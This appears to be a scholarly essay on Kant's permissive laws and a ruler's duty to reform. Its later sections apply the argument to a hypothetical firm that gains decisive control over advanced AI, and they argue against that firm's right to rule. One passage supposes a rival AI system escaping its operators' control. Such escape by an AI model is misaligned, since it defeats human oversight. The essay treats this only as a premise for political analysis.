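Lawyers would call this a power-conferring rule, like the rules about wills. Nobody has to make a will, and without those rules you could still write down who should have your piano, but the paper would bind no one. Kant's permissive law would make driving stakes into a meadow binding on others, as the law of wills does for the paper. Byrd and Hruschka (2012) explain in *The permissive law in the Doctrine of Right* that it gives people the authority to own physical things and to hold claims. Kant says the law supplies an authorization "that could not be got from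 mere concepts of right", namely to put everyone else under an obligation they would not otherwise have. That wording fits a law that creates a new power better than one that excuses an old wrong.

Brecher replies that without the permissive law, claiming things would wrong others. In Kant's example, if you wrest an apple from my hand, you interfere with my body, and my right to freedom lets me resist. But if I have left the apple on a wall and gone for a walk, you can eat it without touching me. My right to freedom alone would not let me stop you by force, and I would wrong you if I did. The permissive law lets me have a claim to the apple while I am away, so it makes rightful something that would otherwise be wrong. If Brecher is right, Kant's theory of property also starts from a prohibition.

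The dispute is partly about how to translate Kant's phrase *nicht allemal*. Kant asks whether there are morally indifferent acts and, if so, whether we need permissive laws to account for them. He answers that the authorization would *nicht allemal* concern an indifferent act. Hruschka translates the phrase as "not always", which leaves room for permissive laws about some indifferent acts. Brecher translates it as "certainly not" and cites nineteenth-century dictionaries in support. Brecher acknowledges that Kant uses the phrase to mean "not always" in two other places in the same introduction, so the wording alone does little to settle the dispute. But Kant then explains that an indifferent act needs no special law. This reason applies to all indifferent acts, which favours Brecher's reading.

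Some readings fall between these two. Weinrib, as Vujeva reports, thinks the two works differ because *Perpetual Peace* applies the idea of a permissive law to public right and *The Science of Right* applies it to private right. This seems sensible, since a king who already runs the courts wants to know how long he may continue, whereas a farmer in the state of nature wants to know how her claim could bind anyone. Vujeva's own view is that Kant's basic principle of right does not forbid possessing external things because it does not cover them, and that the permissive law extends the principle to do so. On this view, Kant in both works builds a qualification into a law because people could not otherwise fulfil the duty it imposes.

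### What "provisional" applies to

The farmer who fenced a field had only a provisional right to it. Kant divides her acquisition into three parts: she takes control of the land, gives others a sign that she means to keep it, and places everyone under an obligation to stay off. She can do the first two by herself, but the third requires a common will, which does not exist yet. The permissive law lets her claim count in advance of that will on two conditions. Her acquisition must be consistent with the idea of a general will, and she must be ready to submit to a state once the others agree to found one. Under public law her right can become conclusive (Kant's word is "peremptory"). Hruschka and Byrd think the state completes a right she already had in unfinished form, whereas Flikschuh thinks property rights become possible only under public authority.

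A provisional right is one that remains open to rival claims which nobody has the authority to settle. Pinheiro Walla argues that reading "provisional" as "temporary" is therefore imprecise. A provisional right could last for centuries if no one founds a state, while a conclusive right could end within days if the owner sells. Ypi extends the idea to property held under a state. A state settles claims among its own citizens, but its borders also bind outsiders who had no say in them, so even a citizen's title to land remains provisional until people everywhere live under a common authority.

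In *Kantian Provisional Duties*, Heather Roff applies the same word to duties, listing four in Kant that depend on enabling conditions. Two concern the first acquisition of property and the first founding of a civil society. The other two fall on rulers. Autocrats must govern in a republican manner, and sovereigns must eventually carry out the three preliminary articles that allow delay. Roff argues that someone disabled by civil war or a natural disaster may have no such duty while the hindrance lasts, a view that has the merit of not demanding the impossible. Her book on the international responsibility to protect also includes a chapter titled *Kant's permissive laws* (2013).

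Pinheiro Walla objects that Roff confuses a duty with the particular acts that would fulfil it. If the king cannot open courts this year, he still has the duty and must pursue it by other means or at a later time. She calls such a delay "moral prudence". She reserves the word "provisional" for acquired rights because only their power to bind other people is unsettled, so the word does not apply to the king's duty to free the duchy.

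The difference matters because a king could exploit it. If his duty lapses whenever he is unable to act on it, a king without judges has no duty to open courts, and no reason to train judges either, since training them would only bring the duty back. Roff need not accept this conclusion, because she says that the duty binds strictly wherever people are able to act, and the king is able to reopen a law school. Still, it is safer to say that he has the duty all along, because he then has to explain what he is doing about it, even in a year when he can do very little.

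### Whether the concept does any work

The historian Brian Tierney doubts that permissive law can do what Kant wants from it. In two articles from 2001, he traced the idea from Gratian, a twelfth-century compiler of church law, to Kant's theory of property. In *Permissive Laws and Teleology in Kant's Juridical and Political Philosophy*, Klein (2022) treats Tierney's scepticism as a third approach alongside those of Brandt and Hruschka.

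One can put the doubt as a dilemma. If fencing the meadow wrongs other people, it is hard to see how a permission could make it right, and if it wrongs nobody, the farmer needs no permission. The king does not seem to need one either. He has a duty to free the duchy and knows that a hasty restoration would fail, so he can work out for himself that he should prepare first and hand over later.

The doubt is more damaging for property than for reform. The king could work out for himself that he should wait, but his neighbours might conclude otherwise and march in to free the duchy tomorrow. A permissive law gives them a reason to hold back that the king's private calculation does not. It also restricts what the king may consider, so he may not count the loss of the duchy's taxes.

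Klein argues instead that existing interpretations have problems because they separate permissive laws from Kant's practical teleology, his view of human affairs as directed toward an end that we have a duty to pursue. Klein places the whole system of rights within that teleology and reads Kant's *Science of Right* as a "realist utopia".

This view has some merit. Kant lets an unjust constitution stand "until" things are ripe. If constitutions only decayed, or rose and fell in an endless cycle, that word would be empty and the miller would be waiting for nothing. Klein models permissive laws on the "postulates" of Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason*, which are claims, such as the immortality of the soul, that morality gives us grounds to accept although we cannot prove them. Brecher objects that a permissive law is a norm about what people may do, not a claim about how things are. Brecher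 is right, but a norm directing a ruler to wait for something still makes little sense if that thing cannot come.

In *Theory and Practice*, Kant says that the duty to work for a better future holds as long as nobody has shown such a future to be impossible. The ruler needs only this modest hope of progress for the permission to make sense. He doesn't need the firmer belief that the republic will come about without his effort, and it would be bad to encourage that belief in a king who already finds reasons to put off the law school.

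### What the king owes

Brandt and Brecher agree that the king's neighbours must leave him alone while the conditions for delay hold, but they disagree about what he owes the miller.

If Brandt is right, the king wronged the miller in the third year, even though he could not have opened the courts any sooner, and so owes him something. The king should at least not tell the miller that he received justice, and should keep a record of the case so that the duchy's own court can reopen it. If the mill is gone by then, the king should pay for it. Ypi, who insists on redress, would look for it mainly in the new public authority, because in her view what matters most is how states now act to overcome their one-sided beginnings. That would do little for the miller, since it would not restore his mill.

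If Brecher is right, the king did the miller no wrong by delaying, and he wrongs people only when he stays after the permission has run out, as he did with the weaver. The year it ran out then separates people who have a complaint from people who don't. A king who relies on the permission should be able to show, for each year he stayed, what still prevented him from leaving and what he was doing about it.

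The licence may still leave the miller with a claim to compensation. A town about to flood can be entirely right to dig a channel across a farmer's field, but it should still pay for the crop. Similarly, the permission could be conditional on the ruler making good the losses that the delay imposes on particular people. Brecher doesn't argue for this condition, but it is compatible with the licence reading. It would also answer the most natural worry about that reading, that the miller bears the losses from a delay meant to benefit everyone.

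The farmer who got to the field first may hold it until a public authority settles the matter. If Hruschka is right, a ruler who got to power first cannot use the farmer's case to justify holding it on the same terms, because the law that helps the farmer confers a power to acquire things, which is a different concept from the permission to delay reform. The same objection would apply to the directors of a firm that built the most powerful AI system before anyone else.

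The argument is hardly stronger if Kant used one concept of permission throughout. The farmer's permission lasts only until the others are ready to found a state, and then she may not resist them. It also covers only land and other external things, whereas the ruler holds power over people. Kant denies that a state is a possession anyone could acquire by arriving first.

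## The view that holding public power brings a duty to reform it

Nobody gains a right to rule by arriving first, but a ruler may have authority for a different reason. The king's courts settle disputes that would otherwise go to whichever party was stronger, and his subjects need courts regardless of his ancestry. The strongest argument for a duty of reform starts from the premise that the king has this authority. Its intended conclusion is that he can't have the authority without a duty to reform it, even if he would prefer to.

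### One ground for the right and the duty

Weinrib argues in *The Principles of Constitutional Reform* (2019) that people who study constitutions often lament the erosion of liberal democracy while using theories that give no grounds for objecting to it. For example, if a constitution is just whatever basic rules a country's officials accept, then moving from dictatorship to democracy and moving back are changes of the same kind. Weinrib draws on Kant to argue that bringing about liberal democratic government is a public duty and that retreating from it is a public wrong.

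The argument uses a constitutive principle, which determines whether something is a state, and a regulative principle, which determines whether a state is just. Similarly, in chess, the rules about how the pieces move determine whether two people are playing chess, while advice about controlling the centre bears on whether they are playing well. A badly played game is still chess, but a game that lets one player move the other's pieces is a different game.

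An unjust state can therefore still be a state. If only just governments had authority, almost nobody in history would have had a government to obey. But Weinrib must also explain why a ruler with authority may not settle for an unjust state, which requires a common ground for the two principles.

On Kant's view, a king may order a miller to accept a judge's ruling because without common courts the miller and his neighbours would be at one another's mercy, and each of them has a right not to be. The king's wisdom and ancestry give him no such authority. His right to rule rests on his subjects' right to freedom, and some of what he does with his power violates that same right. Suppose a law reserves every public office for forty families, so that everyone else must live under decisions they can never share in making. If the king tells a critic of this law that his subjects' freedom is no concern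 of his, he rejects the only good justification he had for giving the miller orders.

So nobody can claim the right to rule and refuse the duty to reform. A king who refuses is still king, because his courts still do what makes a state a state, but he has no consistent defence of holding the office.

One might object that a king who has saved his subjects from lawlessness owes them nothing further, since "better than nothing" does not imply "as good as possible". If a bus driver faints and a passenger takes the wheel, she has to stop the bus safely, but she doesn't owe the others a better bus. The passengers, however, needed only to be rescued from a crash, while Kant's subjects have a right to independence from the will of others, including the king's. Courts give them only part of that independence, so the king still owes them the rest. Weinrib's argument has much less force against a ruler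 who thinks, with Hobbes, that people need a state mainly for their safety.

### Why a bad beginning does not cancel authority

Kant discusses changes of constitution in §52 of the *Doctrine of Right* (6:339–341), which W. Hastie translated into English in *The Philosophy of Law* (1887). He begins by calling it futile to search for a government's historical origin, because the first subjects left no record of their submission to law, which was probably forced. He adds that it is culpable to search for that origin in order to overthrow the present constitution. He also holds that people must obey a government that a revolution has installed.

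These claims are consistent if the principle is constitutive. Whether something is a state depends on what it does now, and the miller needs a judge regardless of how the first judge was appointed. Whether a ruler came to power rightly or wrongly makes no difference. A president who won a fair election has the same duty of reform as the king if the constitution excludes half the people from public life.

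If the duty to reform comes with the power to make and enforce law for everyone, a usurper cannot escape it by admitting that he has no right to rule.

An opposing worry is that success seems to excuse the crime, because anyone who seizes power and keeps the courts open gets the same authority as a lawful heir. Kant forbids the seizure, but he has nothing to deter a usurper who expects to win. The view can only make power less attractive, since the usurper must work to give away the office he gains.

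### Arrangements that have no authority to reform

Now suppose that the king's law gives people in the hill villages no legal standing. Anyone may take their goats or their children, and no court will hear their complaints. Weinrib calls an arrangement "barbarous" if it denies some people any rights, and argues that it has no authority to reform. The term goes back to Kant's *Anthropology* (1798), which classifies political conditions by which of law, freedom and force they have. Barbarism is force without law or freedom, unlike despotism, which has law and force but no freedom.

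The king lacks authority to *reform* his treatment of the villagers because reform allows for delay, and delay would preserve no legal order for them. Suppose he offered to extend the courts' protection to them over two decades, first to their goats and then to their children. A schedule makes some sense for the miller, who has courts of a sort while he waits, but the villagers have none. The king must stop treating them as prey at once, and he can, because stopping takes no preparation. He must then build a legal order with them, which is closer to founding a state than to reforming one. Until he does, Kant's case for obedience gives them no reason to obey him.

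It is less clear whether the king has authority over the townspeople, who do have courts. If law binds only when someone makes it in the name of all, he seems to lack authority over them too. By the same reasoning, the slaveholding United States would have had no authority even over its free citizens. One could say instead that the king has authority over the townspeople but not the villagers. The town's courts could then stay open, but he could also use his decent treatment of the townspeople to make his rule look respectable. On either view, he may not make the villagers wait for reform on a schedule.

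Exclusion from political power is not by itself barbarism in this sense. Kant's "passive" citizens, such as servants, could not vote, but they could own things and go to court. He insisted that all of them except women must be able to work their way up to full citizenship. In *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought*, Taylor (2006) finds no reason in Kant's philosophy, beyond the prejudice of his time, why a wealthy widow who depended on nobody should not vote. By Kant's own standard, his ideal constitution contained a defect that its rulers would have had a duty to correct.

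### How a ruler finds out what to change

A ruler who has authority practices moral politics in three steps. First, he compares the constitution with the republican standard to find where it falls short. Next, he works out a change that would bring it closer to the standard and that the legal order can survive. Then he enacts the change by law and starts comparing again. If the judges are the king's courtiers, for example, he might first give them fixed terms and salaries, and a few years later consider who ought to appoint them.

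A king on his own will be bad at finding out what is wrong, because he has never suffered an injustice like losing a mill, and his officials have every reason to tell him that things are fine. Kant's remedy is public criticism. In *Theory and Practice* he calls "freedom of the pen" the only safeguard of the people's rights, and he argues that a ruler who suppresses it keeps himself ignorant of problems he would fix if he knew about them. Such a ruler contradicts himself, because he claims to act for the people but will not let them tell him what is wrong.

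Kant had worked out the limits of this freedom in his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). An army officer must carry out an order he thinks foolish, but he may later publish an article arguing that it was. Kant calls the article a "public" use of reason and the officer's thinking on duty a "private" one, which nearly reverses the usual meaning of the words. Taylor's chapter *The Progress of Absolutism in Kant’s Essay “What Is Enlightenment?”* (2012) explains that readers and critics, unlike priests and officials, question each other's assumptions. People thereby learn to judge for themselves, which they will have to do when they govern themselves.

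The essay ends with an image of a seed in a hard shell. The seed is people's capacity to think freely, and Taylor takes the shell to be the monarch's power, which keeps order while people argue. As the seed grows, it presses against the shell until it breaks. Taylor infers that free discussion leads people to question any ruler who is not accountable to them, including the one who protected the discussion. This goes somewhat beyond the text, since Kant says only that free thinking eventually affects "the principles of government", but it fits his later writings well.

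Kant also thought that only an enlightened monarch with a large army could safely say "Argue as much as you will", because a free state would not dare to. Taylor explains that a half-enlightened public might censor ideas it disliked. Kant's own career suggests that a monarch is just as likely to censor them. Under Frederick II's successor, ministers censured Kant for his religious writings and threatened him with unpleasant measures. Kant promised to write no more on religion and kept the promise until that king died in 1797. So the freedom to criticize needs legal protection, which the king can provide long before the duchy is ready for elections.

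Taylor thinks a ruler should not try to speed up reform by suppressing popular prejudices. A monarch who cannot yet introduce a republic should come as close to one as conditions allow, and a government that decides which opinions people may print moves further from one, even if the people end up better informed. A ruler may, however, build schools. In 1784 Kant complained that rulers had no money for public education because they had already committed it all to the next war, and he asked only that they not hinder private efforts. By 1798 he held that schooling would work only if the highest authority in the state planned it and kept it going.

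### Better rule or a different ruler

So far the king could do everything the duty requires and remain sovereign. He could appoint independent judges, free the press and build schools, and still make every law himself. Does the duty also require him to give up his power to make the laws?

Section 52 can be read either way. Kant says that whoever holds constituting power must change the *kind of government* "gradually and continually" until it agrees "in its effect" with a pure republic. A king might reasonably take this to mean he should govern as a republic would. But Kant also says there that the old forms of state, which served only to make people submit, must give way to the original, rational form. This form is the true republic, whose laws depend on no particular person.

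Kant's interpreters disagree about what a republic requires. Cronin and, in one of his books, Kersting hold that separating lawmaking from execution is enough, which would seem to let a suitably restrained monarch stay. Taylor argues that a republic also needs an elected legislature. Kant gives the legislature powers that would be strange if it consisted of the monarch. He says that citizens must consent through their representatives both to war in general and to each declaration of it, and that only the people's deputies may levy taxes. He also lets the legislature depose the head of the executive, although it may not punish him.

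On Taylor's reading, Kant's apparent indifference to who holds power concerns the executive. A king may continue to carry out the laws, but he must give up sovereignty to lawmakers who can remove him. Taylor therefore calls absolutism enlightened only insofar as it is "ultimately self-extinguishing".

Demiray (2021), in *The Incongruity Between Kant’s Republicanism and His Conception of Sovereignty*, goes further and argues that a republic can have no sovereign person or office. In his view, Kant's three forms of sovereignty are three forms of despotism. He presents this as a correction of Kant and calls Kant's idea that sovereignty must belong to some determinate person archaic, so his argument is weak evidence for what Kant meant. But he gives a good reason for thinking that better rule cannot be enough, which he takes from the historian Quentin Skinner's account of seventeenth-century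 English republicans. They held that people who live under a ruler's discretionary power are unfree even if he never uses it, because they keep their liberties only as long as he chooses.

If the king's authority rests on his subjects' right to be independent of others' wills, then governing them well fulfills only part of his duty to them. Even under a gentle king, they still depend on his will. Governing better cannot change that, because the dependence comes from the position he holds.

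Kant praises Frederick for ruling as an autocrat in a republican spirit and sets no date for such rule to end, so he seems content to let it continue indefinitely. But in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), a late work that includes an essay on human progress, he describes such rule as a duty that monarchs have "in the meantime" (*vorläufig*), because the republican constitution will not arrive soon. That qualification makes little sense if ruling in the right spirit fulfills a monarch's whole duty. Kant also says that no actual state will ever match the idea of a perfect republic, but this is equally true of states with a parliament, so it gives a king no reason to withhold one.

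An objection from the opposite direction is that a monarch who keeps his subjects under tutelage until they are mature seems much like the fatherly ruler, whom Kant considered the worst despot imaginable. Taylor replies that the fatherly ruler aims at his subjects' happiness, as he conceives it, and keeps them dependent on him for it, while the reforming monarch aims at their independence. This reply works for a monarch who is actually reducing his subjects' dependence, but one who talks about their maturity every year without giving up any power is still a fatherly ruler.

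"Gradually" need not mean slowly. In §52, Kant contrasts a constitution that changes its shape while the legal order continues, which he calls metamorphosis, with one that dies and starts again, which he calls palingenesis. The editors of Public Reason (2021), the journal issue in which Demiray's paper appeared, summarize an argument by one of them, Zachary Vereb, that metamorphosis can have sudden thresholds, as when a pupa becomes a butterfly. An absolute monarch who signs a law transferring legislation to an elected chamber makes a drastic change in an afternoon without interrupting the legal order.

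But the king may not choose just any replacement. Kant denies that the sovereign may switch from one of the three forms of state to another at his own discretion. Even a sovereign who chose democracy could wrong the people, who might detest it and prefer another form. This is better read as a limit on how the king leaves than as a reason for him to stay. If he alone decides who will rule after him, he acts as one-sidedly as his grandfather did in seizing the throne.

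### Louis XVI and the Estates General

Kant's main example of a sovereign who gave up power is Louis XVI, who did so by accident. By the late 1780s the French crown could not pay its debts, and Louis summoned the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had last met in 1614. It opened in May 1789, and in June the commoners declared themselves a National Assembly. Kant calls the king's decision "a very serious error in judgment", which is odd because the decision was so close to what §52 requires. Presumably he means it was an error if Louis wanted to stay sovereign.

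In Kant's account, Louis left it to the people to take on the debt and divide it among themselves. This gave them the power to tax. They also acquired power over the government, because people who must pay a government's debts need to be able to stop it from running up new ones through extravagance or war. The monarch's sovereignty disappeared entirely rather than being suspended.

Kant argues that Louis could not have claimed the power back once the accounts were in order. A defender of the crown might say that the assembly had tacitly promised to do this one job and then disband, but Kant holds that such a promise would be void. Whoever holds supreme legislative power governs the people only through their common will, and has no authority over that will itself. A contract obliging the people to return the power would have to bind them as the supreme legislator, but nothing can stand above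 a supreme legislator to hold it to a contract. He concludes that once a republic exists, it need not return power to its previous holders.

This is the source of the ban on moving backward, and it fits Weinrib's claim that retreat is a public wrong. Even a ruler who may delay a reform may not cancel one already made. But elsewhere in the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that a monarch whom rebels have driven out keeps his right to the throne, because the rebellion was unjust. He would presumably say that Louis's case is different because Louis handed the power over. The distinction conveniently lets Kant welcome the new French constitution while condemning revolutions, but it fits the history badly. Louis tried to annul the commoners' declaration within a week, which makes it hard to call what happened a transfer.

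Taylor thinks the example shows why a monarch would ever do his duty. Competition with other states makes a ruler want a richer and better educated population, so he loosens his control over trade, religion and the press. War then leaves him short of money, and he gives up power in return for taxes. Each step suits him at the time, but together they end his sovereignty. Allen Rosen, another of Kant's interpreters, doubts that self-interest can lead a monarch beyond the early reforms, and thinks Kant had to hope that moral education would bring about the later ones. Louis's case partly supports Taylor, because Louis did give away real power out of need. But he did so without foreseeing the result, and later rulers have had his example to learn from.

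### A duty that subjects may not enforce

Suppose the king understands all this and does nothing. His subjects may write pamphlets and petition him, but Kant forbids them to use force, even against a ruler who has broken the original contract. This raises the question of whether the king's duty to reform is a duty of right. In the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that a right is connected with an authorization to coerce. If I owe you money, for example, a court can make me pay. Nobody can make the king reform, so perhaps his "duty" is only a recommendation.

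Kant replies to Hobbes that the people have rights against the head of state that they cannot lose, although these are not rights to coerce him. To enforce the duty, somebody would have to decide that the king had broken it, and that decision would have to bind both him and the people. Whoever could make it would be the real sovereign, and the same problem would arise again with them. The lack of enforcement therefore comes from the king's position and is not evidence that he owes his subjects nothing.

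That is right, but it does little to help the weaver, who lost her workshop while the king was neglecting the reforms. It also makes an unwilling ruler's position very secure. Reform itself improves matters by changing who can enforce what. Once there is a parliament, Kant allows it to refuse the executive's demands, and the sovereign legislature may remove the head of the executive. A king who separates the powers therefore gives others a lawful way to hold him to the rest of his duty. If he intends to reform, he has good reason to do this early, in case he later changes his mind.

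### If the firm does secure a common legal order

Suppose the firm with decisive control over advanced AI has passed the constitutive test, leaving aside whether a private firm could ever count as a state. It publishes general rules, and its tribunals hear outsiders as well as customers. Its decisions are enforced, and no government could do the same job.

The firm's lack of a mandate would then be no reason for it to ignore its subjects' disputes, and it could not answer demands for reform by saying that it never asked to govern. It might still use the bus passenger's defence, arguing that people need protection from a rival's unsafe system, that it provides this protection, and that it owes them nothing more. This might justify blocking the unsafe system, but it would not justify setting the terms on which everyone else may use AI, which is most of what the firm does. For those terms to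 bind people who never agreed to them, the firm has to appeal to the need for common law, and by making that appeal it takes on the duty of reform.

If the firm cuts off a whole country and lets nobody there challenge the decision, it has no authority over those people and may not make them wait ten years for a hearing. It also has to leave its critics alone, and not suing them isn't enough, because people may be using the firm's systems to write their complaints and to look for other people's. The firm would be acting as a censor if it tuned those systems to bury the complaints, or if it filtered out popular errors to make the public ready for self-government sooner.

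The firm's duty to reform would extend to its own position as lawmaker. Representatives of the people who live under the rules would have to take over making them, while the firm, perhaps with the same engineers, could go on running the machines as an executive that the representatives can dismiss. The directors could not satisfy the duty by handing control to a government they favor or to a foundation whose board they appoint. If they called an assembly only to decide who should pay for an accident, and gave it power over the rules to get the bill paid, they could not take that power back afterwards.

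Taylor's mechanism is less likely to work here than it was for kings. Louis needed his subjects' money, but a firm whose systems earn enough to maintain themselves may never need to ask anyone for anything, and it may not need an educated public either. It would have to start giving up power when nothing forced it to. The most useful step it could take then is to give an outside court the practical means to stop its systems, so that its other promises no longer depend on its willingness to keep them.

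## The view that a self-appointed controller gets no permission

A duty of reform allows time to carry it out. A king who must give up making the laws, for example, may first train judges and draw up a register of voters. A strict reader of Kant will say that a firm with decisive control over advanced AI has no such latitude, because its position is not like the king's. On this view the firm is more like a man who has taken over a town's waterworks and promises to run them fairly. His timetable for reform is irrelevant, because he should hand back control today or stay on as an employee who takes orders from the town council.

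### A legal order that can do without the firm

The permission to delay covers a ruler only because the legal order depends on him. If the king disappears, his judges have nobody in whose name to give judgment, and his constables have nobody to answer to.

Suppose the firm disappears from a country with a working parliament. The courts still sit, the police still answer calls, and parliament can soon pass a law on AI. Many people lose a service they relied on, and some suffer badly. But they still have a common judge, so they have not fallen into the anarchy that Kant's footnote on constitutions is meant to prevent.

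On Kant's account, as Ripstein explains, public institutions have moral powers that private persons lack, however good those persons are. The firm might govern AI much better than parliament would, but that would not give it the authority to do so. Similarly, a retired judge may understand boundary disputes better than anyone on the county court, but she can no longer issue a binding ruling on one.

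Varden (2010), in *Kant’s Non-Absolutist Conception of Political Legitimacy*, applies a similar standard to states. An absolutist thinks people must obey whoever rules effectively, and a voluntarist thinks they must obey only those they have agreed to obey. Varden finds a third, republican view in the *Doctrine of Right*, on which a state must meet certain institutional requirements before anyone has political obligations to it. A firm could have overwhelming power and a billion signed user agreements without meeting any of these requirements.

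Kant's ban on rebellion also counts against the firm. The ban protects a ruler from his subjects, and in a country with a parliament the firm is a subject. Kant argues that if a people reserved a right to use force against their ruler in certain cases, they would be claiming lawful power over him, and he would no longer be the ruler. A firm that promises to obey the courts unless safety requires otherwise claims the same power over the state.

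The firm also cannot justify taking control by claiming that everyone will be happier. Kant derives external right entirely from freedom and says that the pursuit of happiness must not interfere with it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004), he therefore rejects greater happiness as a reason for a people to overthrow their state. Those people would at least be seeking their own happiness, while the firm would be deciding what makes other people happy.

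In the second appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant makes a passing remark that gives the firm more support. He says that someone without enough power to protect the people against all others has no right to command them. Suppose a rival's AI system could shut down the country's power grid, and only the firm can stop it. The firm might conclude that the government has lost its right to command and that the right has passed to the firm.

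The second half of that conclusion does not follow. Kant says that a ruler needs the power to protect people, but he does not say that anyone with that power may rule. If power were enough, a gang that outgunned the police would become the government. The firm would also have to show that something other than the firm had made the state too weak to protect people. If parliament cannot protect people because the firm ignores its orders, the firm can fix that by obeying them.

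### A possession held in good faith

The firm's defenders may turn to article 2, under which a king who inherited a duchy may hold it until it can govern itself. In a footnote, Kant calls this kind of holding putative possession (*possessio putativa*), which means that someone holds a thing in the honest but mistaken belief that it is theirs. For example, a woman who buys a horse without knowing that the seller stole it has putative possession of the horse, though her possession isn't lawful.

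The permission covers such a possession only during the transition from the state of nature to a civil condition, not when the same mistake is made later under public law.

Kant's translators disagree about a clause in between. In a modern English translation, the permission applies as soon as someone recognizes the possession as merely putative. The German means nearly the opposite, that keeping the possession is wrong, even in the state of nature, once the holder recognizes it as merely putative. Shell (2005), in *Kant on Just War and ‘Unjust Enemies’*, reads the clause in this stricter way and adds that, until the holder recognizes this, nobody can force them to give way without wronging them. Honest belief therefore protects the holder at first, and the permission then seems to give a holder who has lost that belief more time to put things right during the passage to public law.

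A firm that seizes control today by breaking into its rivals' data centres and disabling their systems clearly fails these conditions. Public law already applies to it, and it knows it is breaking that law. The king could say that when his family acquired the duchy, every state in Europe accepted that one state could inherit another. There is no comparable body of opinion that a private party may take charge of a technology for the whole world.

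A firm that simply won the AI race has a better case. It bought chips, hired engineers and trained its systems until it could dictate terms to everyone. It broke no law, and states regarded each step as lawful. But these steps gave it a right to its machines, not to the power over people that it now claims. Article 2 makes the same distinction between land and the society living on it. The firm may own its data centres as the king owns his forests, but that does not entitle it to decide whether a laboratory abroad may build its own.

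The firm would also struggle to plead an honest mistake, since people who believe a thing is theirs do not usually describe themselves as its trustees. If the firm said it honestly believed someone had appointed it trustee for humanity, it would have to name the legislature or treaty that did so.

Kant thought that states still live in a state of nature with one another, and article 2 is a rule for that condition. It forbids new acquisitions, which counts against the firm if it argues that its power over people abroad arose where no common law existed. Kant also knew of trading ventures that had turned into rule over foreign peoples, and he does not offer the traders a permissive law. He complains that Europeans brought soldiers into India under the pretence of setting up businesses, then oppressed the inhabitants and stirred up wars among the local states.

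### Acting first and justifying later

The political moralist's first maxim, *fac et excusa*, is to seize power, at home or over a neighbouring people, and give reasons later. Kant says politicians prefer this order because giving reasons in advance would require them to find convincing ones and wait for counterarguments. Once they have acted, the boldness of the deed makes them look sincere, and success is their best defence. The method works especially well at home, because whoever seizes supreme power also makes the laws, which subjects must obey without debate.

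A self-appointed trustee can fit this description without lying. A firm's directors might decide in private to block all rival systems, do so, and the next day publish a thoughtful document about the common good and invite comments. The comments may be excellent, but they come too late to affect whether the firm takes control. The directors could have sent the same document to a legislature months earlier, when a refusal would still have stopped them.

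The firm will probably say that if it had not acted, someone worse would have. Kant's list includes a version of this excuse too, under *si fecisti, nega*, "if you did it, deny it". A ruler who has overpowered a neighbouring people blames human nature, saying that anyone who does not strike first can expect to be conquered. But everyone can use this excuse, and the rival that lost the race could have said the same about the firm.

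The charge of *fac et excusa* does not cover everyone who acts first, however. It concerns a person's maxim, the principle they act on, and two people can do the same thing on different principles. Suppose the directors learn on Monday that a rival's system will escape its operators' control by Thursday, and no legislature can hear them in time. They have no choice but to block the system and explain afterwards. The emergency may permit this, but it does not permit them to keep control once it is over. Their conduct should show by the following week which principle they acted on. Directors acting in good faith would put the matter before a public body and accept its decision, while Kant's politician would treat the emergency as a reason to stay in charge.

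### Law that begins in force

The firm's defenders can reply that every existing state would have failed these standards. Ypi doubts that any state has a clean historical title, and Kant himself expects the first legal order to begin by force and to fall far short of the ideal (8:371). If the courts we now respect grew out of conquest, it seems unfair to hold the firm's beginnings against it.

But Kant is describing how states are likely to begin. His opponent, the practical man, infers that whoever has power will not let the people dictate laws to him. A steward who treats the passage as permission is siding with that opponent.

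The lectures of 1793–94 are more helpful to the firm. In notes by Johann Friedrich Vigilantius, who attended them, Kant asks whether there is any exception to the principle that might must not replace right (27:514–516). He finds one in the state of nature. People have a duty to leave that condition, and he thinks that only force can get them out, so a natural law permits someone without a mandate to compel others. Brecher adds that the force is also obligatory, since it is the only way out.

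The exception applies only if no legal order exists yet and the force serves to establish one. A chieftain who compels feuding families to bring their quarrels to a common court may meet both conditions. The firm fails the first wherever people already have courts. A legal order can exist before its legislature has written a rule on every subject, so the firm could not use a lack of law on advanced AI to show that the state of nature continues in this one area. For example, the lack of a traffic code when the first cars appeared did not entitle the largest carmaker to impose one.

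The firm also gets no permission by claiming to found a legal order for the whole world, above the existing states. Kant argues that individuals may be forced out of lawless relations with one another but states may not, because states already have a legal constitution within their borders and have therefore outgrown this kind of compulsion. If even other states may not force them into a wider legal order, a company certainly may not.

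Bernd Ludwig argues that after 1795 Kant dropped the claim that force must come before right. On his view the claim was an experiment, and the coercion that founds a state must be rightful from the beginning. The later *Doctrine of Right* is compatible with this reading. Its remark about the first subjects' forced submission is only a guess about history, and its argument for compelling people to enter a legal order rests on their duty to enter it.

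If Ludwig is right, the firm can no longer rely on the lectures. It would have to show that its force makes people do something they already have a duty to do, but people who live under working courts have already entered a legal order. Shell criticizes Ludwig on a different point. Ludwig suggests that the duty to leave the state of nature might not immediately apply to a small and very peace-loving people, and Shell replies that for Kant the duty holds however benevolent people are. By the same reasoning, the firm's good intentions cannot replace a common judge.

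### An improvement that nobody may undo

The firm's defenders can also cite Kant's ban on reversing an improvement made by an unlawful revolution (8:372–373). Kant adds in the second appendix that a ruler whom a successful revolt has made a subject may not revolt to regain power. Suppose the firm pushes aside several corrupt regulators and sets up a single tribunal for AI that hears anyone's complaints and decides them by published rules. The firm might then argue that governments may not undo its work.

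If the tribunal really is more lawful than what it replaced, it should stay, but the firm need not keep its place above it. Kant's rule protects the improved constitution without rewarding the rebels, so a government could preserve the tribunal and still remove the directors who created it. The firm would also have to compare the whole new arrangement with the old one. The new arrangement has a better tribunal but a worse lawmaker, because a private party now makes the rules, so it is not obviously more lawful overall.

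### Two facts that decide the matter

The case against the firm is strongest where the existing government clearly counts as a state, but some governments do not. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that a tyranny is a state in name only, so people have a duty to replace it at any cost. One of Kant's answers is that a violent revolution leaves no time for people's principles to change. The encyclopedia rightly calls this an empirical claim, which does not rule out a revolt whose only aim is freedom. A firm may therefore be right that it owes a particular government no obedience, most clearly where a barbarous regime denies some people any rights, but it does not follow that the firm may govern in its place.

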